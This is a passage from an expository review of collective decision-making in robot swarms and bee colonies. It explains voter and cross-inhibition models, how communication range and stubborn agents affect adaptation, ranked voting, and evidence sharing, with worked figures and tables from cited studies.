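Their heterogeneous mean-field model assumes that agents with the same number of neighbours behave alike. It also accounts for an agent's neighbours tending to be well connected, since a hub is a neighbour of many agents.

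The model shows when a few supporters of A can overturn agreement on B. Suppose every agent has d neighbours. A lone supporter of A will probably lose its opinion at its next update, but each of its neighbours may adopt A first. If an agent adopts A with probability p when only one of its d neighbours votes for A, then A spreads when d × p is greater than 1. The table gives the smallest pooling error at which A spreads, calculated from the model's equations.

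| Neighbours per agent | Smallest α at r = 2 | Smallest α at r = 1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no minimum | no minimum |
| 3 | no minimum | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.90 |

An agent with two neighbours, one supporting each option, would face a tie if their votes had equal weight. But A's supporter votes more often, so A wins even when agents follow the exact majority. With more neighbours, a single supporter of A is outnumbered.

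Copying works from any starting point, but more slowly when agents have fewer neighbours. At r = 1.11, while A has few supporters, their number grows by about 11% per update if every agent hears all the others, and by about 5% if each has two neighbours. With one neighbour, the number does not grow, because each agent copies whatever it hears.

Reina and colleagues then simulated 500 agents on scale-free networks, in which most agents have few neighbours and a few, called hubs, have very many. The share of agents with k neighbours falls as k^(−γ), so a larger γ means fewer hubs and fewer connections overall. They ran 100 simulations for each of three values of γ: 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1.

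With fewer hubs, the swarm chose A over a wider range of pooling errors and quality ratios, but took slightly longer. The equations predict a modest gain. If the least-connected agents have two neighbours and r is 1.11, the smallest safe α falls from about 0.89 at γ = 2.2 to 0.82 at γ = 3.1. The gain was larger in the simulations. When every agent had at least three neighbours, γ made little difference. This fits the table, where the benefit at this quality ratio comes almost entirely from agents with two neighbours.

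Agents in a ring did much better than the model predicted, and those with few neighbours decided both quickly and accurately, because clusters of agents that support the better option can grow. Suppose each agent hears two others on either side, follows the exact majority of votes, and r is 1.11. Three adjacent supporters of A will then keep supporting it, because each hears at least two votes for A and at most two for B, and votes for A count for more. The next agent along hears two votes for each option and joins them, so the cluster spreads around the ring. If a random 20% of 500 agents start with A, the chance of at least one such cluster is about 96%. In a well-mixed group, A would need 47% initial support to win.

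The clusters that froze the circle under the earlier majority rule therefore help A here, because quality now affects the count itself. Under the earlier rule, it affected only how often agents reconsidered. When Reina and colleagues rewired the ring at random while keeping six neighbours per agent, the results moved towards the model's predictions. Fewer connections and more clustering thus affect accuracy separately, although a short communication range often causes both.

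### Why a settled group misses a change

A group that has reached consensus may have to reconsider. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* gives the example of flying robots monitoring a forest fire that suddenly changes direction. A swarm using the weighted voter model would miss such a change once it had reached consensus, because its agents explore only the option they support.

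Prasetyo, De Masi and Ferrante (2019), in *Collective decision making in dynamic environments*, tested whether a group can change its mind in simulations of 100 to 10,000 agents. They swapped the qualities of the two options 12,000 seconds into each 40,000-second run. When one option was three times as good as the other, a swarm of 100 agents settled on the better option and stayed with it after the swap, even though it then had only a third of the other's quality. When one option was only 1.05 times as good, 100 agents did not reliably find the better option even before the swap.

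Mean-field equations do not show this problem because they assume an infinite population, in which support for the losing option shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Some agents are therefore always left to notice the change. Prasetyo and colleagues found that their equations predicted adaptation in cases where the simulated swarm did not adapt.

### Stubborn agents as scouts

One remedy is to give each option a few zealots, agents that never change their opinion. Zealots can prevent agreement in a swarm whose agents copy one another, but they also keep visiting their option and reporting on it. If that option becomes the best, they advertise it for longer and can win over the rest of the swarm.

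Even a few stubborn agents can prevent consensus. When 5% of agents were stubborn, split equally between the options, and the quality ratio was 1.05, even swarms of 1,000 and 10,000 fell far short of consensus. In the equations for copying, with negligible exploration time, the better option gets only about 69% support, and this falls to about 55% when 20% of agents are stubborn.

Prasetyo and colleagues therefore tried ten stubborn agents, five for each option, in swarms of every size. At the same quality ratio, the equations predict 60% support for the better option among 100 agents, 90% among 1,000 and 99% among 10,000. In the simulations, the two larger swarms adapted well, but the swarm of 100 did not converge at this ratio, though it did adapt at a ratio of 3.

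### Switching at random

Prasetyo and colleagues also tested spontaneous switching as a remedy. After copying a neighbour, each agent changed to the opposite opinion with a small probability p. Every agent therefore occasionally acts as a scout, and no agent has a permanent role.

If p is very small, the swarm responds late and at an unpredictable time. With 1,000 agents and p = 0.0001, one agent in the whole swarm tries the other option about once every ten rounds of updates. At r = 1.05, a single supporter of the better option has about a 5% chance of converting everyone. The swarm therefore needs about 20 attempts, or 200 rounds, which take roughly 23,000 seconds in this simulation. A swarm of 10,000 makes ten times as many attempts per round, and its response times varied much less.

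If p is too large, agents keep leaving the better option and the majority shrinks. In the simulated swarm of 10,000, p = 0.001 gave a good response and a large majority, but p = 0.02 moved the swarm towards an even split. Designers can tune p to favour speed or accuracy. Stubborn agents need less tuning and gave small swarms more predictable response times.

### Robots that keep looking around

Robots can also explore options they do not support. In Talamali's version of the weighted voter model, robots wander at random throughout the run and advertise their option more often the better it is. A robot that accepts another's opinion first travels to the new option to measure its quality. Talamali tested two additions that let robots act on what they find themselves.

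Under the Compare rule, a robot that comes across an option clearly better than its own may switch to it. Under the Forget rule, a robot abandons its option with a fixed probability at each step and can then commit to whichever option it encounters. Forgetting requires almost nothing of a robot, but comparing requires it to remember one quality estimate while making another.

In simulations with 50 robots and three options, both rules let the swarm adapt when a better option appeared, the best one disappeared, or the best two swapped quality levels. Comparing was faster when the options were close in quality. When an option of quality 0.8 appeared beside one of quality 0.7, robots that compared took about 5,500 steps to agree on the better one, while robots that forgot took about 12,000.

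The Forget rule also needs careful tuning. When robots forgot once every 100 steps on average, nearly all runs adapted. When they forgot once every ten steps, they could hardly agree on anything, and when they forgot once every 10,000 steps, they seldom considered the new option. The Compare rule also has a setting, the smallest improvement that justifies a switch, but its effect is easy to predict. If a designer sets it to 0.2, the swarm ignores smaller improvements.

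### When less is more

Talamali then varied the communication range in a swarm of 200 robots, using the options of quality 0.7 and 0.8. The robots moved in a 1-by-1 square. With a range of 0.05, a robot had between one and two others within range on average, and every run adapted. With a range of 0.5, it had about 157, and no run adapted under either rule.

Crowding had a similar effect. At a fixed range of 0.1, swarms of 50 always adapted, but when Talamali put 500 robots in the same space, only 80% of runs adapted with the Compare rule and none did with the Forget rule.

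Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *When less is more*, extended this work with mean-field models and experiments with 50 physical Kilobots. The robots had to agree on the best option currently available, and only those near an option could sense it. With all of the several voter-model behaviours the team tried, the swarm adapted better when robots had fewer communication links. According to The Engineer's *Swarms of robots work better with fewer opinions*, robots that communicated within 10 cm adapted much more quickly than those that broadcast to the whole group.

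This is surprising because a longer range also lets the discoverer of a better option reach more peers. A simplified calculation shows why that does not help. Suppose nearly every robot supports B, and a few have discovered that A is better. If a supporter of A has n others within range, each of its messages reaches n potential recruits, but it also hears n robots advertising B. Doubling n doubles both how fast it recruits others and how fast they win it back. On average, it gains r recruits before it switches back to B, whatever the range.

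The recruits, however, must travel to A and measure its quality before they can advertise it. Meanwhile they keep hearing messages for B, and one may be enough to win them back. If m such messages arrive on average during this delay, and they arrive at random, a recruit remains with A until it can advertise with probability e^(−m). Each advertiser of A therefore produces an average of

r e^(−m)

new advertisers. A spreads by recruitment only if this number is greater than 1, so m must be below ln r. The limit is 0.69 messages at r = 2 but only 0.13 at r = 1.14, the quality ratio in Talamali's tests. A tenfold increase in range multiplies m by about a hundred. New discoveries can still add supporters, but if others win them back quickly, they never build up.

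### Which update rules does this apply to?

More neighbours make it harder for a group to adapt when agents respond to messages as they arrive and new recruits need time before they can advertise. This need not happen if each agent finishes advertising and then polls just one neighbour. Prasetyo and colleagues' agents followed this rule, and a hundredfold increase in density made no difference to how well they adapted. An agent with 100 neighbours still copied only one, and did so after it had advertised its new option. Density mattered only when it was so low that agents often found nobody to copy.

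Aust, Talamali and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Benefits of Limited Communication and Slow Sensing in Collective Monitoring*, found the same effect in simulated Kilobots that used cross-inhibition instead of copying. The task was collective perception on a floor of blue and yellow tiles. All 50 robots started out committed to blue, as if it had been the more common colour until then, but most tiles were now yellow. A run counted as a success if more than 70% of the swarm, averaged over five minutes, supported yellow.

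Robots estimated how common a colour was by taking 15 samples, four seconds apart. A new recruit broadcast rarely at first and more often as its samples came in. With this one-minute delay, a longer communication range made the swarm less likely to adapt. Shortening the sampling time gradually removed this disadvantage, because recruits could persuade others before the majority silenced them.

Their mean-field model gives the same result. At a short range, its only stable state is a majority for yellow. Beyond a certain range, a majority for blue is also stable, and a swarm that starts with one can switch to yellow only through a large random fluctuation.

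### When slow sensing helps

When robots had few neighbours and noisy estimates, the swarm adapted in time only if the robots sampled slowly. This may be partly because slow sampling gives better estimates. A robot that takes more samples, or drives farther between them, is less likely to judge the whole floor by one patch of colour.

To separate the two influences, Aust and colleagues gave the robots artificial estimates with the same amount of noise at every sampling speed. Without noise, swarms with short-range communication adapted at any speed. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, they again adapted only if the robots sampled slowly. More accurate estimates therefore cannot fully explain why slow sampling helped, and the team could not explain the rest. Their mean-field model does not show the effect because it leaves out noise.

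### Letting only part of the swarm decide

Another way to reduce communication is to let fewer robots take part. In *SubCDM* (2025), Fuady, Tarapore and Soorati proposed that a swarm start with a small group of deciders and add more only if they fail to agree. The other robots can save energy or do other work.

The copying formula suggests why this should work. In the experiment, 100 simulated robots had to decide whether black or white tiles were more common, and r was 1.94 on the easiest floor and 1.08 on the hardest. According to the formula, a well-mixed group that starts evenly split needs about 9 agents to choose the better option in 95% of runs on the easiest floor, and about 74 on the hardest. A swarm that always uses all 100 robots therefore uses far more than it needs on the easiest floor.

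Fuady and colleagues tested two ways to form the group, both using the weighted voter model to make the decision. In the leader-based version, one robot recruits those within direct range, then those one link farther away, and so on, until two group sizes in a row produce the same decision. This group is not leaderless, although the leader only manages its size and does not choose the option.

In the distributed version, every robot decides at random whether to join, and keeps its role for 20 seconds on average. Each robot also tracks how often the deciders around it disagree with its opinion. The more they disagree, the more likely it is to join next time. More robots therefore join when the choice is difficult, without anyone having to measure the difficulty.

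Both versions were about as accurate as the full swarm and used fewer robots, but took longer. The leader-based group tended to stay in one part of the arena, so it sampled the floor unevenly. It also did worse when robots communicated less often or the leader broke down. The distributed group spread out more evenly and coped better with faults, but it needed the other robots to relay messages, so they were not entirely free for other tasks.

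The team tested only floors that didn't change. On a changing floor, the distributed version could have the same problem as any group in consensus, because nothing prompts the other robots to join once the deciders all agree. Robots outside the group could act as scouts instead, but they would need a way to report what they found.

### How much communication is right?

The right amount of communication depends first on whether the group will have to choose again. A bee swarm stops deliberating once it moves into its new home, so it has little reason to decide more slowly just to allow for late discoveries. Robots that monitor a fire do need to be able to respond to late discoveries. They could communicate over a long range for their first decision and a short range afterwards, but none of these studies tested that.

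A group's ability to adapt depends mainly on how many opposing messages a recruit hears before it can advertise. A designer can reduce this number by shortening the communication range, having robots send messages less often, or speeding up measurement, as long as the estimates stay accurate enough. Robots could also ignore messages until they have advertised their new option at least once. The density results of Prasetyo and colleagues suggest that a long range would then do little harm.

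Communication can also be too sparse. Robots that never meet cannot agree. If quality affects only how often agents vote, an agent needs votes from at least two neighbours for quality to influence its choice. Moving robots can manage with very few neighbours at a time because they meet different ones as they travel. In Aust and colleagues' arena, a Kilobot with a 10 cm range would have averaged fewer than one neighbour. Fixed sensors with so few neighbours would split into isolated groups, some of which might never receive information about the better option.

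## What changes when there are more than two options?

Almost all the equations so far, and most of the experiments, have only two options. Exceptions include the five nest boxes on Appledore Island and the simulated arenas with up to 12 sites. More options make the problem harder. If ten options start with equal support, the best one has a tenth of the group behind it instead of half, so the group is more likely to lose it by chance. The rest of the group can be split among the other nine in many ways, and the same number of agents must sample five times as many options.

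### Copying among many options

The weighted voter model extends easily to n options. Let xᵢ be the share of the group that supports option i, whose quality is ρᵢ, and suppose exploration takes no time. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(m − 1/ρᵢ)/g

where m = x₁/ρ₁ + … + xₙ/ρₙ is the average of 1/ρ across the whole group. The best option has the smallest 1/ρ, so m is larger than that as long as anyone supports something else. Its support therefore keeps growing, and an infinite group settles on it from any start that includes some of its supporters, provided there are no asocial updates.

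A middling option can gain support for a while before it fades. Suppose three options have qualities of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 and start with equal support. The second gains supporters at first because the third is losing them quickly, but its support shrinks once the third has few left.

Extra options slow the decision only a little. If the best option, A, has quality 1 and the others have quality 0.5, support for A grows from an equal share to 99% in about 4.6g with two options, 6.8g with ten and 9.2g with a hundred.

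Accuracy is the larger problem in a finite group. Supporters of inferior options also copy one another, but those switches don't change A's support. If all the inferior options have the same quality, the earlier formula for A's chance of winning still holds, with N/n initial supporters instead of N/2. The table gives this chance for 100 agents.

| Number of options | r = 2 | r = 1.14 | r = 1.03 |
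|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 99.9% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 5 | above 99.9% | 93% | 49% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 74% | 28% |
| 20 | 97% | 49% | 15% |

At r = 1.14, A needs about 23 initial supporters to win 95% of the time. That takes 46 agents with two options and 230 with ten, so the group must grow in proportion to the number of options.

### How a local vote can eliminate the best option

With three or more options, a local vote may produce no majority. The simplest remedy is plurality, in which an agent adopts the most common opinion in its group even if fewer than half hold it.

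Suppose A has quality 1, B and C have quality 0.5, and agents vote in groups of three, keeping their own opinion if all three differ. A was found late and has 15% of the support, while B has 45% and C has 40%. A supporter of B or C switches to A only if both its neighbours support A, which has a probability of 2.25%. Supporters of B and C reconsider twice as often as supporters of A, but A still gains only 3.8% of the group per period g and loses 5.4%. A's support shrinks to nothing and B wins, although A is twice as good and would have won under copying.

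In general, if x is A's share and its rivals are equally good, A grows only if

r x(1 − x) > the sum of the squares of its rivals' shares

At r = 2, A needs 33% support against a single rival but only 20% against two rivals of equal size, because supporters of either rival seldom form a local majority. This advantage may not last, since the larger rival gradually wins over the smaller one's supporters.

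Many options also make voting slow. With ten equally popular options, two random neighbours have only a 9% chance of agreeing on an option other than the agent's own, so most votes leave the agent's choice unchanged.

### Inhibition among several equal sites

In the two-option model of cross-inhibition, stop signals remove equal numbers of supporters from both sides, so they don't change the size of a lead. With a third option, they can. Suppose 30 scouts support A, 20 support B and 20 support C, and all stop signals are equally strong. Meetings between supporters of A and B still remove equal numbers from both sides. But supporters of C meet supporters of A one and a half times as often as they meet supporters of B, so they remove three of A's supporters for every two of B's. The larger of two groups thus loses more supporters to the third, which works against any lead.

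In 2016, Reina and colleagues proved that the honeybee model of Pais and colleagues, extended to three equally good sites, stays deadlocked however strong the stop signals are. To break the deadlock, scouts must also recruit more. Reina and colleagues therefore changed the model so that a single number, the signalling ratio S, sets how strongly scouts recruit and inhibit relative to how readily they discover and abandon sites on their own.

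For n sites of equal quality v, on the same open-ended scale as before, the model has two thresholds:

S₁ = n − 2 + 2√(2n − 3)/v + 1/v²

S₂ = (n − 1)(n − 2) + (n − 1)√((n − 2)² + 4/v²) + 1/v²

Below S₁, the swarm always ends in deadlock. Between S₁ and S₂, both deadlock and a decision are stable, so the outcome depends on the starting point and on chance. Above S₂, the swarm always chooses a site. With two sites, the thresholds coincide.

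| Equal sites | S₁ for v = 1 | S₂ for v = 1 | S₁ for v = 5 | S₂ for v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 27 | 4.1 | 24 |
| 7 | 13 | 63 | 6.4 | 60 |

Ties between better sites are still easier to break, but this effect shrinks as the number of sites grows. Raising the sites' quality from 1 to 5 cuts the signalling needed to guarantee a decision by 85% with two sites, but by only 5% with seven. S₂ grows roughly with the square of the number of sites, which suggests a limit to how many equally good sites a swarm can consider at once.

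The earlier test with five identical boxes cannot show whether real swarms have such a limit, because the dances for all five boxes pointed to the same place. A better test would put the boxes in different directions.

### One superior site among several inferior ones

Too much signalling is a risk when one site is better than the rest. Reina and colleagues studied three sites, the best with quality 5. When it was twice as good as the other two, a low signalling ratio guaranteed that the swarm chose it, but with a high ratio the swarm could settle on either of the others. When the inferior sites had 90% of its quality, the guarantee held only for signalling ratios below about 2.1. At those ratios, less than half of the swarm supported the best site, which may be too few for a quorum. At 97%, no signalling ratio guaranteed the best site. Adding more inferior sites made wrong decisions more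 likely.

As with two sites, scouts can reduce this risk by starting with little signalling and increasing it, because a stable majority for the best site appears at a lower S than stable majorities for the others.

Swarms might also use a fixed level of signalling. The level that best distinguishes one superior site from the rest grows in proportion to the number of sites, much more slowly than the level needed to guarantee that a tie is broken. Reina and colleagues argue that natural selection should favour the lower level, because a bee swarm rarely finds many sites of almost exactly equal quality. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the signalling ratio in real swarms and compared it with the number of sites nearby.

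### How noise affects larger choices

Zakir and colleagues also extended their comparison of copying and cross-inhibition to three and five options. The best option had quality 1, the others had quality 0.92, and asocial updates favoured all the options equally. Under copying, cohesion fell markedly as options were added, even when less than 10% of updates were asocial. Under cross-inhibition, adding options barely changed cohesion until roughly 15% of updates were asocial, but each added option lowered the noise level that caused deadlock.

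Extending their two-option equations gives approximate figures. The figures for copying use the qualities above, while those for cross-inhibition assume that the options are equally good and that agents become uncommitted when they receive conflicting asocial information.

| Options | Copying: support for the best, 5% asocial | Copying: support for the best, 10% asocial | Inhibition: an even split is stable above | Inhibition: no option can keep a lead above |
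|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 66% | 40% asocial | 40% asocial |
| 3 | 67% | 51% | 23% asocial | 28% asocial |
| 5 | 57% | 37% | 12% asocial | 22% asocial |

Part of the decline occurs because the noise is spread across more options. With five options, only one asocial update in five favours the best, compared with one in two when there are two. In tests with other biases, copying still rarely produced a sizeable majority among more than three options once any updates were asocial. Cross-inhibition did produce such majorities, though sometimes for an inferior option.

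Adding a third option sometimes makes agreement easier. When the added option was very poor and noise was moderate, copying produced slightly more cohesion than it did with two options. The few agents that adopted the poor option seldom advertised it, so they behaved much like the uncommitted agents in cross-inhibition.

Simulated robots choosing among three options closely matched the equations. The 24 trials with physical robots used only two colours, so the three-option case has not yet been tested on hardware.

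### Voting with rankings

All these rules let an agent name only one option, which hides a lot of useful information. Suppose seven robots rank three sites as follows.

| Robots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |

If each robot casts a single vote, B wins with three votes. Yet four of the seven robots prefer A to B, and five prefer A to C. The Borda count also counts lower rankings, giving a site three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. A wins with 16 points, ahead of B with 14 and C with 12.

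In *Discrete Collective Estimation in Swarm Robotics with Ranked Voting Systems*, Shan, Heck and Mostaghim tested this idea with 20 simulated e-pucks. The robots had to agree on how much of a tiled floor was black, choosing from ten answers: 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each robot used the tiles it had crossed to judge how likely each answer was. It advertised its current answer for longer if that answer seemed more likely, then held a vote using its own ballot and those it had received.

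The team compared the Borda count with three other methods. In the first, each robot voted for one option. In the second, the single transferable vote, the robots eliminated the option with the fewest first places and passed its votes to the next choice on each ballot, repeating this until one option had a majority. In the third, direct comparison, the robots exchanged quality estimates and adopted the option with the highest estimate.

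On floors with randomly scattered tiles, the Borda count reached zero error far faster than the other methods. It also did better than them except when the robots had to decide very quickly. Single votes led to large errors in quick decisions and beat direct comparison only when the robots took more than about 400 seconds.

The transferable vote was disappointing because there were usually more options than ballots. Several options then had no first-place votes, and the robots eliminated one of them at random, even if it was everyone's second choice. The seven-robot example has a similar problem because A and C tie for last place. If the robots eliminate C, A wins, but if they eliminate A, B wins.

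Clustered black tiles made every method worse. The Borda count still did best overall, but giving it more time barely reduced its error. At long decision times, single votes and the transferable vote did almost as well.

The task also suited rankings because a robot could rank all ten answers sensibly from one set of observations. If it estimated that 35% of the floor was black, it would probably rank 25% and 45% next. A scout that has visited only two of ten nest sites, by contrast, has no information for ranking the other eight. Shan and colleagues propose testing the method on site selection and on floors with several colours.

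### From one winner to a full ranking

If a swarm has ranked all its options, it can move straight to the second-best site when the best becomes unavailable. Crosscombe and Lawry (2021) extended the problem from choosing one option to ranking all n in *Collective preference learning in the best-of-n problem*. They point out that agents in the usual version gather information about every option and then discard all of it except which one is best.

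Ranking is a much larger problem, because eight sites have 40,320 possible orders. Agents can build a ranking by comparing two sites at a time. In belief fusion, each agent keeps a table of every pair of sites and records which one it believes is better, or marks the pair as unknown. When two agents meet and disagree about a pair, the entry becomes unknown. If only one of them has an opinion, the other adopts it.

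One simulation compared belief fusion with Borda voting between pairs of neighbours. Thirty robots ranked eight sites with qualities from 0 to 7, and each robot could remember its measurements of only two sites at a time. When the measurements were accurate, both methods ranked the sites well and belief fusion was faster. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, three times the difference in quality between one site and the next best, Borda voting had a median error equivalent to about two wrong pairs out of 28. Belief fusion had a median error equivalent to four to six wrong pairs, depending on the version, and was no longer faster.

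Belief fusion did worse because it spreads early opinions too readily. Suppose two robots wrongly believe that site 3 is better than site 5, and a third believes the opposite. When the third robot meets one of the others, its entry for that pair of sites becomes unknown, and the next time it meets one of them, it adopts their mistake. Borda voting breaks ties at random, so minority opinions survive longer and can still spread. However, robots using Borda voting agree less. In the noisiest tests, two robots disagreed on nearly three pairs on average, compared with less than one under belief fusion.

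Borda voting also needs shorter messages. A ranking of the eight sites takes at least 19 bits, which would fit into a Kilobot's three-byte message, while a table of comparisons takes at least 45. But a robot would need considerable memory and processing to pack and unpack such short messages. With simple encoding, the ranking takes 128 bits and the table 448.

### Ranking places on a patrol

*Collective Ranking of Environmental Signals through Gaussian Belief Propagation*, from August 2026, applies ranking to security patrols. Eight simulated robots visited 40 places and ranked them by the strength of a radio signal, as if looking for a hidden transmitter. The researchers compared three ways of combining measurements. Two averaged the robots' estimates for each place, and one of these gave more weight to robots that had visited the place more often. The third, Gaussian belief propagation,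 also adjusted the estimate for each place using those for neighbouring places on the patrol route, giving closer neighbours more weight.

Belief propagation gave the most accurate rankings and led to agreement soonest at every noise level. The averages became much worse once a noisy reading had more than about a 20% to 25% chance of putting two places in the wrong order. Belief propagation remained accurate even when that chance was 45%, which is close to guessing, because it used information from neighbouring places to help rank those with few or poor readings.

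The three methods ranked in the same order in ten trials with four wheeled rovers, which sorted 14 places in an office lobby by the strength of a real radio signal. The researchers applied all three methods to the same recorded measurements, so differences between the rovers' routes cannot explain the result.

The method works well when nearby places have similar values. The simulation was ideal for it because signal strength declined with distance from a single source. The lobby was a harder test because real radio waves reflect off walls, but it still had only one transmitter. A weak, isolated source between strong neighbours could be harder to find, because the method pulls each estimate towards those around it. The study did not compare belief propagation with voting.

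### Too many options to consider one by one

When there are more options than agents, and each agent can hold only one opinion, some options have no supporters. Shan and Mostaghim (2024), in *Many-option collective decision making*, note that random changes of opinion can bring missing options back, but slow the decision. They tested two methods that track many options, ranked voting and sharing beliefs about how likely each option is. In the tests, robots estimated the mix of colours on a floor.

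The number of options alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because the effect of extra options depended on how they were added. Adding colours lengthened the decision considerably but reduced the error. Dividing the same range of answers more finely increased the error and the decision time and reduced agreement, because neighbouring answers were then hard to tell apart.

*Negative Updating Combined with Opinion Pooling in the Best-of-n Problem* describes another approach for when there are many options. Agents compare two options, treat the result as evidence against the worse one, and pool their opinions. They can therefore reject poor options before they know which is best.

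A group can also search the options as a hierarchy. It divides them into regions, chooses one, divides that region again and continues until one option is left. Zakir and colleagues note that natural and artificial systems often turn a choice among many options into a series of two-way choices.

The copying formula shows how much this could help. Suppose 96 agents choose among 16 sites, one with quality 1 and the rest with quality 0.875. In a single contest with the agents evenly split among the sites, the best site starts with six supporters and wins about 55% of the time. Suppose the agents instead halve the set of sites in four rounds, starting each round evenly split between the two halves. The half with the best site then always starts with 48 supporters, and if the agents judge each half by its best site, they find the best site about 99% of the time. The four rounds take about 127g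 in total, compared with 51g for the single contest.

Judging a half by its best site is the difficult part, because an agent must first find that site. If each agent visits a random site in its half and advertises the half according to that site's quality, the half's effective quality is the average quality of its sites. In the first round, the averages are 0.891 and 0.875, and the group picks the correct half only about 70% of the time. Over all four rounds, its chance of finding the best site is about 57%, only slightly better than in the single contest.

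Choosing between regions by their average quality can make a group discard the best site. A region with sites of quality 1 and 0.4 averages 0.7, so it would lose in the first round to a region with two sites of quality 0.8. Hierarchical search works better if good options lie close together, as strong readings do around a transmitter. Otherwise, agents need to sample each region thoroughly before choosing, or be able to return to a region they have rejected.

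## Do groups choose better by sharing evidence instead of opinions?

A ranked ballot carries more information than the name of one option, but it leaves out the evidence behind the ranking. On a tiled floor, a robot that has read 30 black tiles and 11 white ones broadcasts the same opinion, black, as a robot that has read 21 black and 20 white. Robots could instead share their readings, estimates or degree of confidence. Groups that do this often decide sooner and from fewer measurements, but one robot's mistake can spread further.

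### What could a central observer achieve?

A useful benchmark is an observer who receives every robot's readings. Suppose 52% of a floor is black, the rest is white, and 101 robots each take 41 independent readings to find out which color covers more of it. An observer who goes with the majority of all 4,141 readings is right 99.5% of the time, while a single robot using its own 41 readings is right only about 60% of the time.

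Now suppose the observer receives only one vote from each robot. Condorcet's jury theorem gives the chance that the majority is right. If n voters (an odd number) judge independently and each is right with probability p, that chance is

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

If each voter has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time, a majority of 101 voters 98% and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9%. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong when each voter is wrong more often than right.

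Votes are therefore nearly as good as raw readings here. The observer could match the 101 votes with about 2,600 readings, so voting wastes a little over a third of the evidence. Copying wastes far more evidence than voting does. According to the formula for the weighted voter model, 100 well-mixed robots that start evenly split also choose black about 98% of the time on this floor. But each robot makes dozens of trips before the group decides, and it uses the readings from each trip only to set the length of its next advertising phase. Sharing evidence can mainly reduce the number of measurements and the time a group needs.

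### When everyone makes the same mistake

The theorem fails if the voters' errors are linked. Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.7 on three occasions out of four. On the fourth, something such as a shadow across the floor misleads everyone, and the probability drops to 0.3. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of 101 voters is right only 75% of the time. Adding voters does not help, because the majority nearly always fails on the misleading occasions.

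Pooling the raw readings does not correct one-sided sensor errors either. If every sensor mistakes one black tile in ten for white but never white for black, a floor that is 52% black looks 46.8% black, and the central observer grows surer of the wrong answer as readings accumulate. If the sensors also mistake one white tile in ten for black, the floor looks 51.6% black, and the observer needs about 1.6 times as many readings as with perfect sensors to reach the same accuracy. *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors* (2022) studies swarms in which every robot is inaccurate, whereas earlier work had mostly assumed a few bad robots among good ones.

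A robot's successive readings can also be correlated, especially when the floor tiles are large. Siemensma and colleagues gave simulated robots a way to detect this. On a floor that is half black, independent successive readings should differ half the time. If a robot's readings differ only 20% of the time, it doubles the distance it drives between readings.

Larger groups can also do worse because their members get in each other's way. Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, simulated swarms that decided by majority vote. Accuracy rose with group size and levelled off, as the theorem predicts, when robots could not obstruct each other. When they could obstruct each other, accuracy rose only up to a certain size and then fell.

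### Counting the same evidence twice

A swarm has no central observer, so evidence must pass from robot to robot, and a robot can receive the same readings more than once. Suppose one robot has read six black tiles and four white ones, and another has read five of each. They meet and add their counts, so each has 11 black and 9 white. If all proportions were equally likely beforehand, a black majority is 67% likely. If they meet again and each adds the other's total to its own, both have 22 and 18. After six meetings they have 352 and 288, and each calculates a probability above 99% from the same 20 readings.

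Robots can avoid this by sending only their own readings, but evidence then spreads slowly. They can also keep a separate entry for each sender, which takes memory and requires identification numbers. Ebert, Gauci and Nagpal (2018) used this method in *Multi-Feature Collective Decision Making in Robot Swarms*, where each Kilobot kept only the latest estimate from each sender and deleted it after three minutes.

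Another remedy is to give second-hand evidence less weight. Shan and Mostaghim (2021), in *Discrete collective estimation in swarm robotics with distributed Bayesian belief sharing*, tested this on the same task as the ranked-voting study, where robots choose among ten estimates of how much of a floor is black. Each robot held a belief, a list of ten probabilities, and multiplied it by the discounted beliefs of its neighbours. If two robots exchange beliefs and each gives the other's latest belief a weight of one half, a robot's own evidence comes back to it with a weight of one quarter, then one sixteenth and so on. In total, that evidence counts 1.33 times. With a weight of 0.9, it counts more than five times.

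With suitable weights, the swarm found the right answer in every run, in 102 seconds on average. Robots that copied a random neighbour's answer could also avoid errors, but they took 518 seconds, and one run in ten ended without agreement. When the robots gave their neighbours' beliefs too much weight, they agreed in under a minute, but their answers were off by as much as 17 percentage points on average.

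### Direct comparison

The smallest step beyond sharing opinions is to add a quality estimate to each message. In direct comparison, a robot explores its option, estimates the option's quality, and broadcasts both. It advertises for the same average time whatever the quality. It then picks a random neighbour and adopts that neighbour's option if the neighbour's estimate is higher than its own. It measures the new option's quality itself before advertising it.

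The rule is sensitive to noise because each switch depends on only two estimates. Suppose every estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, roughly what a robot would get from sampling 11 independent tiles. On a floor that is 66% black, a supporter of white that polls a supporter of black switches 93% of the time, and a supporter of black that polls a supporter of white switches 7% of the time. On a floor that is 52% black, the figures are 57% and 43%, so black's net gain from these encounters is about one-sixth as large.

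*Collective Perception of Environmental Features in a Robot Swarm* (Valentini, Brambilla and colleagues, 2016) tested direct comparison against copying and majority rule on floors with these proportions. This original collective perception experiment used 20 e-pucks that began evenly split. The table gives the share of correct decisions and the average time to consensus in 15 runs per setting.

| Rule | 66% black: correct | 66% black: time | 52% black: correct | 52% black: time |
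|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 93% | 138 s | 67% | 184 s |
| Copying | 100% | 179 s | 93% | 362 s |
| Direct comparison | 100% | 76 s | 100% | 303 s |

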